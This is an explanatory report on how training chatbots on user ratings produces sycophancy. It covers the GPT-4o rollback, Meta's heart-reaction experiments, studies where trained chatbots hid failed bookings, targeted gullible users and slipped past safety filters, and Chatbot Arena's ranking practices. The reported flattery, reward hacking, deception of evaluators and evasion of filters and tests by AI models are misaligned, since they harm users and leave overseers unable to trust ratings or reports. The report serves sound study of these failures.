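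The effect of each weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the engineers rescaled the thumbs scores to double the gap between the two answers to 0.30, the flattering answer would win at a weight of only 0.67.

Several changes can together cause a problem that none causes alone. Suppose the thumbs signal has a weight of 1.2, so the candid answer still wins by 0.02 when that is the only change. Suppose another change adds 0.05 to the flattering answer's total and, on its own, leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.15. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.03. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen the candid answer win both times, which fits OpenAI's early assessment.

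Flattery can also become more common well before it wins, because of the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is that model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\tau=0.05$. Training on the primary signal alone reduces the flattering answer's share to 2%. With a thumbs weight of 1, its share is 27%, although the candid answer still has the higher total. The share rises to 50% at a weight of 1.33 and 88% at a weight of 2.

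### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emojis that people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on expert annotators' judgements. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying the weight on hearts while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

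| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rates of hearts come from a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers assigned whole users to a version but treated each prompt as independent.

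People often attach hearts to farewells, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues call the repeated goodbyes reward hacking, because the model raised its reward by copying a surface feature of popular answers without giving better answers.

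Meta gave each of the three reward models its own set of prompts instead of adding up their scores for each answer, so a larger share of the training for one signal left less for the others. If the weights are read as shares, helpfulness fell from 70% of the training to 54% in the version with the highest weight on hearts. One signal can therefore weaken another even if no answer is scored on both.

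The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. In the invented example, a minimum primary score of 0.70 would rule out the flattering answer no matter how much weight thumbs were given. The researchers left this idea for future work, and it would fail if the helpfulness model also overrated flattery.

### Why the A/B test favoured the update

An A/B test assigns users at random, so if one version gets more thumbs-ups, the model is the likely cause. But OpenAI judged the models by thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage, and an answer can do well on all three by pleasing people.

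Suppose the old model in the invented example always gives the candid answer and the new one gives the flattering answer half the time. The average thumbs score rises from 0.60 to 0.675, so the test shows an improvement of 12.5%, but the average primary score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Testing more users would make the company more confident in the improvement without revealing the fall, because the test measures user approval, which is also what training favoured.

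Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. A live test that counts hearts therefore adds little to what the reward model already predicts. Han and colleagues consider the reward model useful for deciding which versions to release, but only together with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

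An A/B test can detect sycophancy if someone looks for it. For example, OpenAI could have asked graders to score a random sample of answers from both models for flattery. It wrote afterwards that its tests had lacked the right signals.

Users quickly complained about the model, though test users had liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to the most vocal users, who may be as unrepresentative as listeners who volunteer song ratings. Users may also have complained because praise that is pleasant in one answer becomes irritating after several days. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ratings from the days after the release could help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published them.

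### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy was common before the April update and in other companies' models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They measured how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action.

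On about 3,000 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

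Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as the models affirming users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is better understood as a difference in percentage points than as a relative increase. A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero.

The figures for general advice and harmful conduct also leave out many answers. A typical model took a clear side in only 885 of the roughly 3,000 advice answers and 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful conduct, so it endorsed far fewer than half of all the harmful statements. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still endorsed conduct much more often than people did under other ways of counting. They also date the tests to between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.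 The version of GPT-4o in the study was from November 2024, so the April update could have amplified the model's sycophancy but did not create it.

Another objection concerns the comparison with people. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably leads to agreement but questions the study's methods and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison depends on whether a chatbot is acting as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. Their study compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and paid crowdworkers gave similar results. Close friends might side with the user more or less often than strangers do, and the study does not show which.

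### How affirming answers affect people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted. They then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified or to one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

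The table shows how much affirming answers changed participants' responses compared with disapproving answers. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7, and all the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
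| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got affirming answers were 10% to 28% less willing to repair a conflict, including by apologising, trying to make things better or changing their own behaviour. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% to 15% higher. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages after disapproving answers and 50% after affirming ones.

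A chatbot trained on such quality ratings would learn to take the user's side. Making the answers sound less friendly did not significantly change their effect on participants' judgement or willingness to repair the conflict. Telling participants that the answers came from an AI system instead of a person did not significantly change these effects either, although participants trusted the AI less.

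Users may also fail to notice the flattery. According to Stanford University (2026), participants could not tell when a model was being overly agreeable, perhaps because models rarely said outright that the user was right. One user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional but suggested that he genuinely wanted to understand the relationship. Someone who wants an objective opinion could give an answer like this a thumbs-up because he thinks he has received one.

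### What one session can show

The researchers assigned the answers at random, so the experiments are good evidence that affirming and disapproving answers have different immediate effects. They are weaker evidence of how flattery compares with an ordinary balanced answer. The chatbot in the live experiment either defended people or told them their conduct was unacceptable, so part of the difference may come from the harshness of the second version. The researchers left out a neutral version because they had found that people often interpreted neutral answers as approval.

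The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live experiment, so some participants may have been in the right, and being more willing to apologise would not necessarily be an improvement for them. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, where Reddit readers had already blamed the writer, but people may care less about those.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again. Someone might feel vindicated after the chat and still call her friend a week later. Flattery over many conversations could have a larger effect than flattery in one, or people could learn to discount it.

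Research over longer periods has mostly examined other questions. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, and the result does not separate the effect of sycophancy from other causes. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. Users initially rated even problematic conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. A thumbs-up given right after an answer would not reflect any regret they felt later.

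### The case for user feedback

Thumbs ratings cost little to collect, and they come from people with real problems to solve. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators following a developer's guidelines may have different priorities from the public. Annotators also can't easily judge whether a recipe worked or whether an answer fitted the user's circumstances.

Negative ratings may be particularly useful. OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Engineers can read the conversations that users disliked and fix any faults they find, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. They still need to check that the fault is real, because people also dislike some good answers. The Meta researchers found that their reward model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users seldom put a heart on a refusal. The Decoder reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin,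 a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained sycophancy into a chatbot after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

Han and colleagues found that new users' ratings were related to whether they kept using Meta's chatbot. When the share of thumbs-ups on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 5% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds. This suggests that the ratings reflect more than a passing mood, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

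User feedback also exposed the problem with the April update, which the company's formal tests had missed. Public complaints made it obvious within two days, and unlike thumbs ratings, they described what was wrong.

### Changes since April 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let some volunteers try models before launch.

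OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes training the model directly to be less sycophantic. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and gave less sycophantic answers a higher reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was lower than with GPT-4o by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

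This time the A/B tests included a measure of sycophancy. But OpenAI does not say whether it had also used the grader behind these results in training. If it did, the model could have learned to score well with the grader without improving as much on sycophancy the grader missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but also found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

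OpenAI updated the default model again on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that 65% to 80% fewer answers fell short of the company's standards for conversations with people in distress.

Making a chatbot less sycophantic may make it less appealing. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog, quotes Meng's warning that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the empathy users perceive and the ease of use that attracts them. Some ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI later let people choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

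## Language models trained against raters who can be misled

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 won approval partly by flattering people. A chatbot can also win approval by hiding a mistake or by encouraging someone to do something harmful they already want to do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call it feedback gaming when a system gets good feedback in ways that do not serve the user. They distinguish this from feedback tampering, in which a system changes people's preferences in a deeper and more lasting way. After feedback gaming, the user still wants the same thing, but her rating wrongly suggests that she got it.

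### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on users' ratings could produce such behaviour. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they had language models play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users in new invented situations, and the model playing the user scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and ignored the rest. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which does not need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held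 the next round of conversations, creating a feedback loop.

| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a trip, table or ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
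| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To play down the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, although the chatbot had behaved well in most conversations at the start. The method learns only from replies that the chatbot produces, but selection can make rare replies common. For example, if 1% of conversations contain a slightly indulgent reply and all of these get top scores, they make up 16% of the thumbs-ups.

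The researchers found the same pattern with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour spread between settings. For example, a chatbot trained to give advice on risky choices also made false claims about bookings.

In the booking setting, ordinary users might sincerely approve of a false report because they could not see that the chatbot's attempt to book had failed. But in the therapy setting, many real people would rate honest advice higher than encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a further test in which only some users rewarded harmful replies.

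### How averages hide targeting

The researchers call a user gameable if a chatbot can get a good rating from them by harmful means. In the new test, the chatbot saw a short profile of each user. Profiles of gameable users suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

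An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose gameable users approve of 50% of candid replies and 90% of manipulative ones, while everyone else approves of 90% of candid replies and 20% of manipulative ones.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Approval from others (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| Always manipulative | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
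| Manipulative only with gameable users | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |

Manipulating everyone would sharply lower average approval, but manipulating only the gameable users gives the highest average, 0.8 percentage points above candour. An A/B test would need about 23,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and the company would then interpret it as an improvement. Breaking the ratings down by group would not expose the manipulation either, because approval rises from 50% to 90% among gameable users and doesn't fall among anyone else.

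Reading the conversations could expose the problem, but when 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none with a gameable user. Williams and colleagues also tried public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often changed little even after training in which every user was gameable, and with 2% gameable users they were no different from the original chatbot's. These tests contain nothing like the user profiles that triggered the harmful replies.

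Targeting works only if the chatbot can tell users apart. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the profile and conversation. In the example, manipulation gets more approval when

$$0.9q+0.2(1-q)>0.5q+0.9(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>0.64.$$

If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be about 86 times as common among them as among other users to raise $q$ that far. If half of users are gameable, it only has to be 1.75 times as common.

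The clue can be unrelated to any weakness. In another version of the test, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. In a third version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to rely on how users responded. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. But half of the users in these versions were gameable, which makes weak clues much more useful. The 2% result came from profiles that gave strong clues, so it does not show that a chatbot could find such a small group from ordinary conversation. A chatbot that remembers past conversations would have more evidence about each user.

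Paid annotators are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about who will judge its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on most of them.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour. One was to mix public datasets of good and bad answers into each round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the added data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

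The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that counted the removed conversations as thumbs-downs. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones it let through.

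In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, had access to the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. A stronger model might catch more of them. But any filter acts as a second rater, so training favours replies that please the user and whose harm the filter misses.

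Real feedback is also hard to filter. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove misleading examples that taught Meta's reward model to penalise appropriate refusals, but this barely reduced the bias. They relied on a separate safety reward instead, but safety scores still fell in both versions of the chatbot trained on heart reactions.

Reading a chatbot's written reasoning may not expose feedback gaming either. When Williams and colleagues told their trained chatbot to explain its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such explanations may also differ from the process that produced the reply.

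### Persuading evaluators who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same kind of training misleads real people, using 45 paid evaluators instead of simulated users. For reading questions, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming problems, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

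The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the other on general votes between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements for the programming task, so they imitated how evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs. Those evaluators had used two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

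In the table, wrong approvals are the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval of all answers (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong approvals before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong approvals after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
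| Evaluators' overall error rate after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Wrong approvals therefore rose by up to 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming, while the models' answers became hardly any more correct. Most evaluators made more errors after the models' training, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Laziness does not explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes for reading questions before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

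Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. Afterwards they were more coherent, with invented evidence that looked more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors misled people much less often.

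### The missing stories

A later check of the code changes how to interpret these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading model received at most 482 tokens, or word fragments, of each story during training, while the stories averaged about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. They therefore had little basis for rewarding correct answers and could mainly reward plausible arguments.

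When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%.

To separate the causes, they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the full story. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their repeat of the original experiment. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original pattern, and the older model or the different prompts must also have contributed.

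Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check long documents. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions it, and that a developer would normally treat it as a serious bug. Chandna and colleagues checked only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault that might still have affected the programs.

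The human results are still evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But the experiment made this unusually likely, because a model that cannot find the right answer can improve its score only by arguing better. The results are much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has the same effect. This also weakens the case made by Williams and colleagues, who cited the human study to support their simulations. The critics, including Micah Carroll, who also worked on those simulations, still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

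### Choice blindness in preference data

Raters may not catch errors in their own recorded preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online. Each read pairs of chatbot answers, chose the better answer in each pair and explained the choice on the next page. In four cases per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

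The 91% result shows that asking people to review or justify their choices may be a poor check on the data. It does not estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because participants had already made their choice before the swap and annotation companies do not normally swap answers. Some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Many of the choices were probably close, which would make the swaps easier to miss. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

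Using language models as judges removes some of these problems but adds others. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then pressed the model to change it, the typical model did so about 91% of the time.

Wu then trained reward models on data in which a random share of the labels pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy barely changed at first, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, and errors reverse 30% of the labels. A's share of the votes becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. A still wins, so a test that only checks which answer scores higher gives the same result. But the fitted Bradley–Terry gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. In Wu's experiment, reversing 16% of the labels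 halved the average gap for a small model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one.

Reversing half of the labels at random removes all information about which answer people preferred. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used a reward model trained on such labels to pick the highest-scoring one. The selected answers were no better than randomly chosen ones, although their scores rose as the number of answers to choose from increased. The highest score rises in this way even when the scores are random. A random number between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, but the highest of 64 such numbers averages 0.98. Developers therefore need a separate measure of quality to know whether answers have improved when their reward scores rise.

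This is a single-author preprint with a small human sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Wu also used a reward model trained on the original labels, rather than people, to judge the selected answers. The human experiment gives no evidence that half of real labels are wrong.

Unlike feedback gaming, random errors also do not consistently favour one kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work may bias errors in one direction by changing what paid raters prefer, though they offer no data to show that it does. Suppose two answers are equally good, but half of the votes come from tired raters who prefer the more comforting one by 1 unit. The comforting answer then wins about 62% of the votes, however many the developer collects.

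### Ratings from real users

The 2024 experiments used models that are small by current standards, and most of the conversations Williams and colleagues simulated had only one or two exchanges. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to increase the harm. A larger model might be better at recognising vulnerable people, but it might also be better at winning approval honestly, as the newer model in the reading task did once it had the full story. Commercial developers also combine users' ratings with other rewards. The simulations show what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how often real users do so.

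Some evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Examples include the chatbot confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy, or writing every message in someone's romantic relationship. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

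In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave thumbs-ups more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems. Training on the ratings could therefore reward such replies. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier of two answers, so it did not reliably prevent this.

About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the risks were also greater when users seemed vulnerable. This pattern resembles the targeting in the simulations, but it could arise because vulnerable people ask for different things. A developer could test for targeting by sending the chatbot the same request with and without signs of vulnerability and comparing the replies.

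Users gave a thumbs-up less often than average when the conversation showed that they had already acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent messages written by the chatbot and later regretted it. Asking for ratings days or weeks later might capture more of this regret, but it would not help with users who still believed something false the chatbot had told them.

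## Chatbot Arena: a public vote used to rank language models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic collect ratings of their own chatbots and publish little of the data. Chatbot Arena is a public website that collects votes on many companies' models and ranks the models by the results. Developers cite the ranking in their publicity, and it can affect which models people use and which companies get funding. A developer therefore has a reason to raise its model's score whether or not the model becomes more useful.

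### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models without naming them. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from affecting the vote, just as hiding a predicted rating keeps it from affecting the rating a viewer gives a film.

The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. A tie counts as half a win for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. The site then puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where the chance that model A beats model B is

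$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

The higher-scoring model wins 64% of the time when the gap is 100 points, and 51.4% of the time when it is 10 points. The site has used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the scores, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded votes and refitting the scores to each one.

In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 ± 10 points, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520 ± 5, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The two intervals overlap, and a 7-point gap means that Carbon would win only 51% of votes between them. Carbon would win 54% against the tenth-place model, which is 26 points behind. Arena's *ranking method* now also gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst positions compatible with all the models' confidence intervals.

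A single score per model can't accurately predict the win rate in every pairing. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. A given difference in scores affected the log-odds of winning 1.37 times as much between two versions of one model as between unrelated models, probably because near-copies differ in few respects, so the better one wins more consistently. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, but a developer who uses uncorrected scores to compare a new version with the old one would underestimate how often the better version wins.

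### Who votes, and on what

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started the site in 2023. It later moved from the research group's website to its own address, lmarena.ai (LMSys, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). According to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, the researchers later formed a company, Arena Intelligence, which at first traded as LMArena. The company and the site are now called Arena.

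In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks. LMArena says its sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by 2026. Taking money from developers it ranks is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that paying customers get better scores.

The site now has separate rankings for tasks such as web development, search and image generation. By 21 August 2026, the text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

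The voters are visitors to the site who choose to vote. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about 12 votes per 100 conversations. Some conversations involve only one model, so there is nothing to vote on. But visitors also skip votes, and those who vote may have different tastes from those who don't.

The prompts aren't a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that software developers are overrepresented among users. A published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. The mix also changes over time, with the share of prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

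### Private tests, unequal data and retired models

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million comparisons, most of them made between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and release only the ones they liked. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found 16 more from Meta on the ranking for models that interpret images, and none from academic laboratories.

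Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice of testing several models at once was older. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. The researchers think it unlikely that a company could develop and test a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

Developers also got very different amounts of data. A company that runs a model can keep the prompts the site sends it. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

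Part of the reason is that the site showed some models more often. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. A company also receives more prompts if it runs several private variants. Recent prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

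Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. Its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. The unannounced change affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

A retired model's score is based on prompts sent before it was retired. Suppose a model wins 50% of votes on English prompts and 70% on others, against rivals that stay the same. At the 2023 share of 23.9% non-English prompts, it would win 54.8% of votes overall and score 33 points above those rivals. At the later share of 43.5%, it would win 58.7% and score 61 points above them. If the site had retired it in 2023, its score would now be about 28 points too low. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model partway through also changed the ranking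 of the other three.

### How picking the best score inflates it

If a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high, even if no one cheats and every vote is sincere. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest was probably raised by it.

Suppose a developer enters ten variants that are exactly equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess of the best of $n$ scores is

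$$\mathbb E\left[\max_{k\le n}\hat R_k\right]-R=c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $R$ is the true score, $\sigma$ is the standard error and $c_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants $c_n\approx1.54$, so the published score is about 15 points too high on average.

| Variants tested | Average excess, standard error 10 | Average excess, standard error 5 |
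|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

A standard error of 10 is realistic for a model with about 1,000 votes. In Arena's coding ranking for 5–11 October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had 911 votes and a margin of error of 20 points, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). In the text ranking that November, a model with 4,262 votes had a margin of error of 10 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard errors were about 10 and 5. An excess of 15 points would lift a model from tenth place in November's ranking to third.

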